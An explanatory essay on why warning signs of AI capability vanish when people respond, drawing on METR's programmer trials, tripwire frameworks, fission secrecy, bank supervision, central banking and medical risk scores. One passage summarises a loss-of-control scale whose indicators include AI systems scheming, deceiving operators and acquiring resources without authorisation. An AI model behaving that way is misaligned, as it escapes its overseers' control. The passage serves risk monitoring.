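# AI warning signs that disappear when people respond to the capability

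## What a warning sign needs in order to be seen

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, announced in February that a trial it had begun the previous August no longer reliably measured how much AI tools speed up programmers. The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number would not take part on those terms.

An *indicator*, or warning sign, is something observable that people use to judge whether AI has reached a given capability, such as a trial result, a test score or a count of cyberattacks. Many people rely on indicators to know how far AI has come. Companies test models before releasing them, governments write computing figures into law, and forecasters put probabilities on benchmark scores. An indicator's *observation conditions* are the things that must hold for anyone to be able to read it. METR needed programmers willing to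 work without AI, and a count of cyberattacks depends on victims noticing and reporting them. A *response* is anything people do because AI has the capability, or because they expect it to. METR's developers responded by adopting AI tools and declining to give them up (a pay cut probably put some of them off as well), which removed the comparison that the measurement depended on.

Sometimes an indicator has a decision attached. A *tripwire* is a capability level at which a company or government has agreed in advance to act, and a tripwire that a company writes into its safety framework is a *capability threshold*. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the agreement as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if that is what it takes. By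 December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework along these lines. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

He asks a good deal of a tripwire. It should connect to a plausible way for society to come to harm, and AI should be able to reach it fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard enough to need advance preparation. The damage without them should be very large, which he puts at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. And the wording should be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", his term for the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run within a year or so. Six candidates come out of this:

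- advice that would let a nonexpert make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help that would make a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons far more damaging
- help that would bring such a state's cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services
- much faster discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- much cheaper professional persuasion
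- automation, or dramatic acceleration, of AI research itself

If the warning sign for one of these capabilities disappears, the safeguards tied to it do not start. Losing a sign can therefore do more harm here than in ordinary forecasting.

### From capability to recorded sign

Take Karnofsky's test for the weapons-advice tripwire. Determined people with no relevant expertise would attempt laboratory work about as difficult as making a weapon, using a harmless substitute, with the model to advise them. A control group would attempt the same work without it. Several things have to go right before anyone outside the laboratory learns the answer:

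capability → observable effect → measurement → recorded sign

The model has to be able to give expert advice, and the advice has to change what novices achieve. Researchers then need a control group with the same equipment and time but no AI, so that they can attribute the change to the model. Finally, someone has to write up the result and share it.

If any of these conditions is not met, no warning sign appears in the record, and an outsider cannot tell why. The model may have lacked the ability, which is the only one of the possible explanations here that would be good news about the model. A safeguard may also have kept the novices from using the ability, the control group may have also been using AI, or the company may not have released the result.

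### Where a response breaks the chain

Most measures of progress depend on the assumption, often unstated, that some input stays fixed. One version of Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is a dramatic acceleration in capability improvements compared with 2022–2024, which he describes as a period of high progress and investment. But the pace of improvement depends on money, computing power and staff as well as AI's contribution. If AI begins to do much of a laboratory's research and the laboratory therefore hires fewer people, progress might continue at the old rate while AI's share of the work multiplies, and the indicator would not move. If the laboratory triples its spending instead, progress speeds up and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from AI. Capping an input can also hide a capability. If a law's requirements are triggered by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations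 used to train a model), a developer may keep its models below the threshold.

Rapid adoption makes a tool's effects harder to measure, because researchers need a comparison group that works without it, and fewer people do without a tool as it becomes more useful. METR mainly lost the developers who expected the most from AI, so its remaining data probably understated the effect. Karnofsky's weapons test would have the same problem if researchers could no longer find novices willing to spend weeks in a laboratory without asking a chatbot for help.

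Secrecy can hide a warning sign even after the effect has occurred and somebody has measured it, because the result isn't published. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes how physicists tried to keep results on uranium fission out of print. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, and several friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to hold back papers on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because those neutrons might sustain a chain reaction and so make a bomb possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its figures, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. The scheme succeeded only in the summer of 1940, as France fell to the German army. Without any government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to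 send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which withheld the sensitive ones.

The findings that physicists withheld that year included a measurement by Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. German scientists got the opposite answer from their own experiments and gave up on carbon. Nobody had built a reactor or a bomb in 1940. The physicists who withheld results were responding to a capability they expected, and they published less as it came nearer.

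### Signs that fail for other reasons

Many indicators stop working even without this kind of response. A test reaches *saturation* when strong systems all score near the top and the scores no longer distinguish them. Karnofsky makes a similar point about the relatively easy evaluations in the early company frameworks. Poor scores on them are reassuring, but good scores are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. Researchers can fix saturation by writing a harder test, as his limit evals are meant to do, but a harder test would not have brought METR's developers back.

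Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. If a company trains a model on questions much like those in a benchmark, the model's score rises but becomes a less reliable measure of its capability, and people usually overestimate the model. When a response removes a warning sign, people usually underestimate the model instead, because the evidence is missing. Some cases fit both descriptions. If a developer keeps its training compute just under a legal threshold, it has made the measure into a target, and the warning sign doesn't appear.

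A self-defeating forecast prevents the event it predicts. For example, epidemiologists forecast a heavy death toll, people stay at home in response, and the toll is light. A lost warning sign differs because the capability behind it does arrive, and someone who predicted that capability was right but has no evidence to point to.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the indicator is itself a count of harm. Karnofsky imagines an AI model that is very useful for committing fraud at scale. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same sort of AI, before losses grow large. He argues that such a capability may not warrant a tripwire because the damage stays limited, and for that purpose the reasoning is sound. But fraud losses would mislead anyone using them to judge what AI can do, because they would stay modest even though the capability was real.

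People make a related mistake, called the *preparedness paradox*, after precautions work. They see that little harm followed and conclude that the danger was slight all along. For example, programmers fixed date-handling software before 1 January 2000, the feared collapse did not happen, and some writers later called the fixes an overreaction.

### Indicators and indications

Intelligence analysts were dealing with missing signs long before anyone tested a language model. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) draws on her career in American intelligence from 1942 to 1980, most of which she spent on warning of attack. She distinguishes indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary may take in preparing for hostilities, which analysts list in advance. An *indication* is information that someone is taking that step.

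The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to AI. It lists seven potential indicators that a system is escaping its operators' control, including scheming, deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and it grades the documented indications. At level 0, nobody has observed any. At level 1, they occur only in research settings, and at level 5, control has broken down and the harm is widespread. Levels 2 to 4 depend largely on incidents in deployed systems, which go from isolated to repeated to widespread. The scale therefore also depends on conditions that allow people to observe these incidents. If developers withdraw a model after its first few incidents, or keep the incidents private, the grade can stay at 2 while the underlying tendency grows stronger in later models.

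Grabo writes that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on an indicator list, and that the best collection system will observe a smaller fraction still. The last days before an attack may bring fewer indications than the preceding weeks, which can lead a reader of the daily reports to conclude that the threat has eased. She also estimates that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report "normal" every day and nearly always be right. A long run of correct "normal" reports is therefore poor evidence that the analyst would notice a change.

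A government's own secrecy can hide a warning sign. American intelligence discovered Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba on 15 October 1962, and President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. In the week between, the agencies could not refer to it in any of their usual publications, so anyone who relied on those publications would have found nothing about the missiles.

An absence can also be an indication, and Grabo includes it in her definition. The best-known example is the story of Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The letter's effect is less certain.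 The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes the letter without mentioning the journals, and leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. If the story is right, Flerov understood what the missing articles meant because he worked in the field and knew what the journals used to print.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that waiting for a sign nobody could dispute, as most watchers would rather do, is a poor basis for military planning. Its cases are Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. It begins with a meeting at which American officers agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning". More than 90 minutes later they were still arguing, and the rest of the group had objected to every definition proposed.

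### What a missing sign is worth

How far a blank record should reassure anyone is a question that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can answer. Let *p* be the probability of the capability before anyone looks, *h* the chance that the sign appears if the capability exists, and *f* the chance that it appears if the capability does not exist. The probability of the capability, given that no sign has appeared, is

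P(capability | no sign) = p(1 − h) / ( p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

Suppose *p* is 30%, *h* is 90% and *f* is 5%. The formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.665), or about 4%. Out of a thousand such situations, the capability exists in 300, and the sign is missing in 30 of those. The sign is also missing in 665 of the 700 situations where the capability doesn't exist. So the capability exists in only 30 of the 695 situations with no sign, and an observer who started at 30% can worry less.

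Now let responses remove the sign in a share *r* of the cases where the capability exists and the sign would have appeared. The chance of seeing it falls from *h* to *h*(1 − *r*), and the formula becomes

P(capability | no sign) = p(1 − h(1 − r)) / ( p(1 − h(1 − r)) + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

With *r* at 80%, the sign remains in only 54 of the 300 situations where the capability exists. The other 246 are among the 911 blank records, so the capability exists in about 27% of them. Finding no sign therefore gives the observer almost no information. An observer who did not know about the responses would still report 4%.

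| Share of true signs that responses remove | Probability of the capability if no sign appears | Probability of the capability if a sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 89% |
| 50% | 20% | 79% |
| 80% | 27% | 61% |
| 100% | 31% | 0% |

A missing sign is reassuring only to the extent that the sign would have appeared if the capability existed. Without responses, the record is blank in 10% of situations with the capability and 95% of those without it, so a blank record is strong evidence that the capability is absent. With responses, the figures are 82% and 95%, so a blank record is only weak evidence of absence. At removal rates above about 94%, a blank record becomes slight evidence that the capability is present, because most of the signs that still appear are false alarms.

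These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that responses remove true signs but not false alarms. If responses also removed 80% of the false alarms, a blank record would still leave the probability at about 26%, but a sign that did appear would still raise it to 89%. Secrecy might well remove both, since a company that publishes nothing also withholds its mistaken results.

The calculation also assumes the observer sees that a result is missing but doesn't know why. Someone who learns that a trial lost its comparison group should stop treating it as a trial that found nothing, and return to 30%. The loss may then itself be evidence of the capability, as the lack of articles in the journals was for Flerov. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also respond to capabilities they only expect.

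## How acting on a signal changes it, shown in bank supervision and medicine

When people expect a response, a signal can change before anyone has acted. Economists have worked this out in detail for financial prices, which traders set by guessing what will happen next. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models supervisors who look to the price of a bank's shares or debt for signs of trouble. American supervisors rely heavily on market information, with good reason, because many traders have money at stake and between them know things that a bank examiner does not. But the traders know that the supervisor is watching, and they take the supervisor's likely response into account when they set prices.

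### A price that already includes the rescue

Suppose each bank has a *fundamental value*, the amount it would be worth if left alone. A rescue adds 30 to that value but takes money and effort, so the supervisor wants to rescue only banks whose fundamental value is below 50. Traders know every bank's fundamental value, but the supervisor does not. If the supervisor rescued exactly the right banks, traders would expect the rescues and pay 30 more for each of those banks.

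| Value if left alone | Does the supervisor want to rescue it? | Price, if traders expect the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 40 |
| 40 | Yes | 70 |
| 70 | No | 70 |
| 90 | No | 90 |

A bank worth 40 trades at 70 because buyers expect a rescue, which is the same price as a sound bank worth 70, so a supervisor who sees that price cannot tell which bank needs help. Every price between 50 and 80 is ambiguous in this way, since it fits both a weak bank and a healthy one worth 30 more. As a bank's condition worsens, its price falls towards 50, jumps to nearly 80 once traders expect a rescue, and then falls again.

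Bond and colleagues prove that no set of prices avoids this problem if the supervisor has no information besides the price. Suppose that both banks trade at 70 and that the supervisor rescues a bank at that price with probability *q*. The weak bank is then worth 40 + 30*q* and the healthy one 70 + 30*q*. These amounts differ by 30 whatever *q* is, so 70 cannot be the right price for both. Suppose instead that no two banks share a price. The supervisor can then identify every bank from its price and rescues exactly the weak ones. Both banks are then worth 70, so their prices must be the same, which contradicts the assumption. There is therefore no *equilibrium*, meaning no combination of prices and rescue decisions in which the traders price the banks correctly and the supervisor responds sensibly to the prices.

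A model with no equilibrium does not predict what people will do, so the economists add a simple trading game to find out. In that game, dealers would lose money by quoting prices for banks in the troublesome range, so they quote none, and the supervisor has no price to read.

Company directors who watch the share price face the same puzzle. A middling price may mean that the chief executive is mediocre but tolerable, or that the chief executive is bad and shareholders expect the board to find a replacement.

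### What the supervisor has to know already

The supervisor can tell the banks apart with some independent knowledge of them. Suppose examiners estimate each bank's value and are always off by less than 15. They will put the bank worth 40 between 25 and 55, and the bank worth 70 between 55 and 85. The price narrows a bank's value to 40 or 70, and the examiners' estimate shows which is right. But if the examiners can be off by 20, an estimate of 55 fits both banks, and the supervisor again can't tell which one it is.

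In general, an equilibrium exists only if the largest possible error is less than half of what a rescue adds. In this example, there is no equilibrium once the error can exceed 15. Market prices therefore cannot replace bank examinations, even in a model where traders know everything about the banks. The supervisor needs the examinations to judge how much of a price reflects the bank and how much reflects the expected rescue.

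A supervisor whose examiners are only just accurate enough can still make mistakes. If the supervisor sometimes rescues banks slightly above the cutoff, traders raise the prices of those banks' securities. Banks that are closer together in value then share a price, which makes them harder to tell apart and leads to more mistaken rescues. Whether this happens depends on the security. A supervisor who watches share prices may rescue too many banks, and one who watches debt prices may rescue too few.

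This problem arises only when the intervention benefits the people who hold the security. Suppose that instead of rescuing weak banks, the supervisor closes them and sells their assets in a hurry to repay depositors, which costs the other investors 20. A bank worth 49 then trades at 29, and a bank worth 51 trades at 51. Banks with different values have different prices, so the supervisor can work out each bank's value from its price without examiners.

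Some evidence suggests that real prices behave this way. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, presumably because investors expected the supervisor to step in. They also cite two studies that found only a weak relation between a bank's risk and the price of its debt when government support was more likely. These findings suggest that investors price in official help, but they don't establish that any supervisor misread a price as a result.

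The economists consider several remedies. Watching share and debt prices together rules out the mistaken rescues that occur when examiners are only just accurate enough, but it does not help a supervisor whose information is worse than that. Publishing the examiners' estimates has the same benefit and limit, but a bank that expects publication may give examiners less access, making their estimates less accurate. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, a later paper by Bond and Goldstein, argues that a government should limit its transparency in some respects.

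A prediction market would work no matter how little the supervisor knew. Traders would buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor rescues the bank and nothing otherwise. The contract would trade at about 1 for the bank worth 40 and about 0 for the bank worth 70, so the supervisor could tell from the two prices together which bank it was. This works only if outsiders can observe and verify the response, which is not always possible.

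Committing in advance to a rule based on the price can keep the market working, but it does not solve the problem. The rule works only if banks of different values trade at different prices, which the supervisor in the example could achieve with a lottery. Banks worth 30 or less would be sure of a rescue, banks worth 70 or more would get none, and the chance would fall steadily in between. A bank worth 40 would have a 75% chance and trade at 62.5, while a bank worth 60 would have a 25% chance and trade at 67.5. The supervisor could then infer each bank's value from its price, but would have to leave some weak banks without a rescue and rescue some healthy ones. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule departs from the supervisor's preferred decisions over a range of values at least as wide as the gain from a rescue, which is 30 here.

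Traders put what they know into a price by trading on it, but they may have less reason to do so if a government acts on the price. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) presents a model in which a government that learns from prices weakens speculators' incentive to trade on their information, so some of that information never reaches the price.

### Central banks that follow other people's forecasts

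A central bank could try to keep inflation on target by reacting to the forecasts that private economists publish. *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 1994) uses a small model to explain why this can fail. In the model, inflation depends on an underlying pressure that only the forecasters can see, on the bank's policy, and on chance. The forecasters want to be accurate, so they allow for what the bank will do.

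Suppose the pressure would push inflation 4 points above target. If the bank ignores the forecasters, they predict 4. If the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by one point for every point in the forecast, they predict 2, because the bank then takes 2 points off and leaves inflation 2 points above target. The bank notices that each point in the forecast now stands for two points of pressure, so it doubles its reaction. The forecasters then predict 1.33, and each point stands for three points of pressure. Whenever the bank reacts with strength *k*, the forecast is 4/(1 + *k*) and the best reaction to that forecast has strength *k* + 1. The two sides never settle because the best reaction is always stronger than the current one.

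The bank could greatly reduce inflation by choosing a very large *k*. Woodford finds this unattractive because a small change in the forecast would cause a huge change in policy, giving the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result in a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and both supply and demand are subject to shocks. Strictly targeting private forecasts is typically incompatible with any equilibrium, and policies that come close to it are likely to work badly. Other forecast-based rules are prone to leave more than one way for the economy to settle, with nothing in the model to determine which occurs. They conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. This resembles the advice that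 bank supervisors should keep their examiners.

Bernanke returned to the subject as a Federal Reserve governor in a 2004 speech, *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, saying that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, add that when a central bank takes account of the market when announcing its plans, market participants may give less weight to their own information, leaving the bank less to learn from them.

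Woodford describes his argument as a variant of the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. Lucas warned that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. An indicator's good record is therefore weak evidence that it will still work once people start acting on it.

Some indicators remain more useful than others when policymakers act on them. Woodford distinguishes indicators that measure a cause of inflation from those that measure expected inflation. His example of a cause is the *output gap*, the difference between an economy's output and its normal level. In his model, a central bank can react to the output gap as strongly as it likes without making it useless as an indicator. But if the bank reacts strongly to the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates,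 which depends on expectations, it can allow arbitrary fears of inflation to cause inflation.

He also describes a mistake an outside analyst could make if the central bank could see the underlying pressure for itself and cancelled it exactly. Inflation would then vary only by chance, and an analyst who compared past pressure with later inflation would find no relation between them. The analyst might advise the bank to stop watching the pressure, and if the bank agreed, inflation would return.

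### A correct risk score that looks wrong

Hospitals can make the same mistake with statistical models that estimate a patient's risk. Doctors often use these models to guide treatment. For example, they may prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whose predicted risk of a heart attack is above some threshold. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that 30 of every 100 patients scored at 30% have the event.

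A hypothetical hospital has 200 patients and a treatment it has never used. A new model correctly scores 100 of the patients at 30% risk and the other 100 at 10%. The hospital treats everyone who scores above 20%, and the treatment halves their risk.

| Patients | Score | Events without treatment | Events once the hospital uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at high risk, now treated | 30% | 30 | 15 |
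| 100 at low risk, still untreated | 10% | 10 | 10 |

Acting on the score has prevented 15 events. But an auditor who compares scores with outcomes finds 15 events where the model predicted 30, and may conclude that the model overestimates the risk. The model also seems worse at ranking patients. A common measure of ranking is the probability that a patient who has the event scored higher than one who does not, counting ties as half. This measure falls from 0.66 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

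This is an instance of a general result, which *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows quickly. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group that scores above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the model is calibrated before doctors use it, it remains calibrated afterwards only if, in each group, either the treatment does not change or the change does not affect the outcome. In this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after use has therefore not improved patients' outcomes.

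The proof is short. Let *t* be 1 if doctors treat a group and 0 if they do not. For each group,

risk after − risk before = (*t* after − *t* before) × (risk if treated − risk if untreated)

A score that is calibrated both before and after use equals the risk at both times. The left side is then zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero too. For the high-risk patients in the example, the right side is 1 × (15% − 30%), so their risk falls by 15 points.

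The assumption of a single yes-or-no feature matters because it ensures that all patients with the same score belong to the same group. Real models use many features, and patients with the same score may respond differently to treatment. If treatment cut the risk to 15% for half of the 100 high-risk patients and raised it to 45% for the other half, there would still be 30 events. The model would look perfectly calibrated even though its use had changed every patient's risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex models, and hospitals that already treated some patients but not others, to later work.

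An auditor also cannot safely assume that a score has helped patients if it looks worse. The hospital might have seen 15 events because the model was wrong about its patients from the start. Trusting a score because it still ranks patients well can be deadly. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most. Those patients die sooner, and because the model had already predicted shorter lives for them, its ranking of patients improves.

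Updating the model on new data can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example accepts the auditor's finding and lowers the high-risk patients' score to 15%. They now fall below the treatment threshold, so the hospital stops treating them, and 30 of them have the event the following year. Another update restores the score to 30%, and treatment resumes. Each updated score matches the previous year's outcomes but mispredicts the next year's, because it changes whether the patients are treated.

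Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*, meaning that a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, studied models that developers retrain after each round of use. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, Perdomo's team asked when predictive performance becomes stable over successive rounds and when it reaches the best achievable level. The hospital's score never becomes stable, because a small change around the threshold determines whether 100 people get the treatment.

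Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a score helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. In the example, clinics without the score would have 30 events per 100 high-risk patients and clinics with it would have 15. Comparing outcomes before and after the hospital adopted the score is less reliable, since other things may have changed at the same time. They also suggest models that predict the risk under a stated treatment. A prediction of 30% risk without treatment and 15% with treatment would still be correct after the hospital acted on it.

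### What carries over to AI

The bank problem arises because the people who set the signal look ahead. Most AI indicators do not reflect expectations. A model's score on a mathematics test in March, for example, is unaffected by safeguards that its developer is expected to add in May. Forecasts and prediction markets about AI do reflect expected responses, so they can mislead in the way that bank prices do. For example, a government might watch a forecast of the chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than $10 billion of damage next year. The forecast might be 5% because AI systems are incapable of such attacks, or because they are capable and the forecasters expect the government to strengthen the country's defences in time. In the second case, a government that did nothing because the number was low would make the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts of the capability and the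 government's response would remove much of the ambiguity, as a contract on the rescue does for banks.

The medical result doesn't depend on anyone looking ahead, so it applies more widely, to any count of harm that people have taken precautions against, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud. Hospitals can allow for the precautions more easily than people watching AI can, because they have records of similar patients from before the treatment, which is how the model's builders knew that the risk was 30%. There are no such records for a new AI capability. A government also couldn't easily copy the randomised comparison, because it would have to leave some hospitals or power stations undefended to count the attacks.

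In most of these examples the signal survives. Traders still quote a price and hospitals still count events, but observers have to interpret the number correctly. The bank model comes closest to a vanished signal when dealers stop trading. The withheld fission results were missing altogether, and readers could not have recovered them from the published papers.

Woodford's preference for measuring causes over expectations applies only partly to AI. A direct test of what an AI system can do is less vulnerable to circularity than a forecast, because the result does not depend on what anyone expects. But people still have to run the test and take part in it. METR's trial lost its comparison group even though it involved no forecasters or traders.

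## The programmer trial that lost its comparison group

METR has run two trials to test whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly chose which of those tasks they could use AI for, and it then compared how long the two sets took. The method depends on developers being willing to list tasks before they know whether they can use AI for them.

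### A slowdown in early 2025

For the first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and received $150 an hour. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When they could, most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and used models that were among the best available between February and June 2025.

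The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown: the developers already knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These findings may not apply to other programmers or to later models.

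The comparison group mostly kept to the rules. Screen recordings showed forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 cases, and the tasks developers deliberately dropped looked much like the rest. But the recordings couldn't show tasks that developers never submitted. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to define, even though AI might have helped more with them. Some selection of tasks had therefore begun while the pay was still $150 an hour.

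### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects. It paid them $50 an hour and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Over the year, many open-source developers had started using *agents*, AI tools such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision.

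| Group | Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these data alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference. Someone who read only the last row might conclude that the new tools were barely useful.

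METR warned against that reading because some developers had refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it regards the trial data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

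### How refusals lower the estimate

A coin flip makes the two sets of tasks alike on average, but only among the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three.

1. The developer guesses which three tasks would be most painful to do by hand and keeps them out of the trial.
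2. The coin flip divides the other seven between the two conditions.
3. Tasks with AI take 54 minutes and tasks without it take 60, so the trial reports a saving of 10%.
4. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the developer's time from 10 hours to 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.9 hours, a saving of 31%.

The trial's estimate is correct for the seven tasks it includes. Collecting more tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 10% without moving it towards 31%. The same bias arises when developers refuse to take part at all, if those who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

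The gap between the true saving and the measured one grows when the withheld tasks are long. A developer in the second trial described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. If the three withheld tasks in the example took five hours each by hand instead of one, the true saving would be 58%, but the trial would still measure 10%.

Some developers failed to finish tasks they had submitted when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Losing tasks after the coin flip makes the two conditions less comparable. Suppose each condition receives seven one-hour tasks and three five-hour tasks, with the same savings as before. The tasks average 56 minutes with AI and should average 132 minutes without it. If developers abandon the three long tasks in the condition without AI, the remaining tasks average 60 minutes,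 and AI appears to save 7% of the time instead of 58%. METR's analysis adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, but in this example that adjustment would raise the apparent saving only to 10%.

This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt it. Developers who believe that AI cuts their time by 20% when it actually adds 19% might withhold the wrong tasks. If their guesses had nothing to do with the real savings, the withheld tasks would be much like the others, and a trial without them would still find savings of about 31% on average.

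*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to check whether developers' expectations were related to the time AI saved. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The expectations therefore seem to be somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and reports no margin of error.

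TFD also tried to account for the missing work by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were absent and that they resembled the ones AI helped most in the data. This raised the estimated overall time saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because nobody can check whether the missing tasks resembled any that developers submitted. For example, a missing task might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90%, which is far above any of TFD's estimates.

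### Pay, parallel work and different tasks

METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the trials, which probably drove some people away whatever they thought of the new tools. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and a developer values an hour of free time at $100. Outside the trial, the developer would do the task with AI in 2 hours for no pay. In the trial, random assignment decides whether the developer may use AI. At $50 an hour, the developer earns $100 for 2 hours of work if AI is allowed and $500 for 10 hours if it isn't. The eight extra hours are worth $800 to the developer, so submitting the task loses $100 on average. At $150 an hour, submitting it would gain $500 on average.

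The same developer would therefore accept the old rate and refuse the new one even if AI had not improved, so the rise in refusals is a poor measure of how much the tools improved between the trials. But low pay alone does not explain why developers withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. Nobody ran the second trial at $150 an hour, so the two effects cannot be separated precisely.

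Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs. If two tasks run side by side for an hour and the developer logs an hour for each, the record counts two hours instead of one. Better records would not fully solve this, because a trial that assigns tasks one at a time may miss the benefit of doing several at once. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing tasks, but it would have remained even if every developer had submitted every task.

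Changes in the tasks developers choose could make AI look more valuable than it is. Some developers told METR that with agents they attempted tasks better suited to AI. Building a chart that would take a day by hand may take an hour with AI, but the saving means little if the developer would not have built the chart without AI. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The trial measured time, so it could not show whether people were getting more useful work done.

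### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

Someone who dislikes working without AI can also join a trial and secretly use AI in the group that isn't supposed to have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely in online studies because AI tools are freely available, and recommends checking with activity logs or screen recordings. Secret use makes the two groups more alike, so it usually hides part of AI's effect, as refusals do.

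Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered a business email, some with an AI assistant and a comparison group without one. Everyone was told to stay on the page, but 31% of the comparison group left it during the task. The researchers saved each answer once a minute and looked for traces of a chatbot, such as fragments of a conversation, or for large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. They estimated that 13% of the comparison group had used AI.

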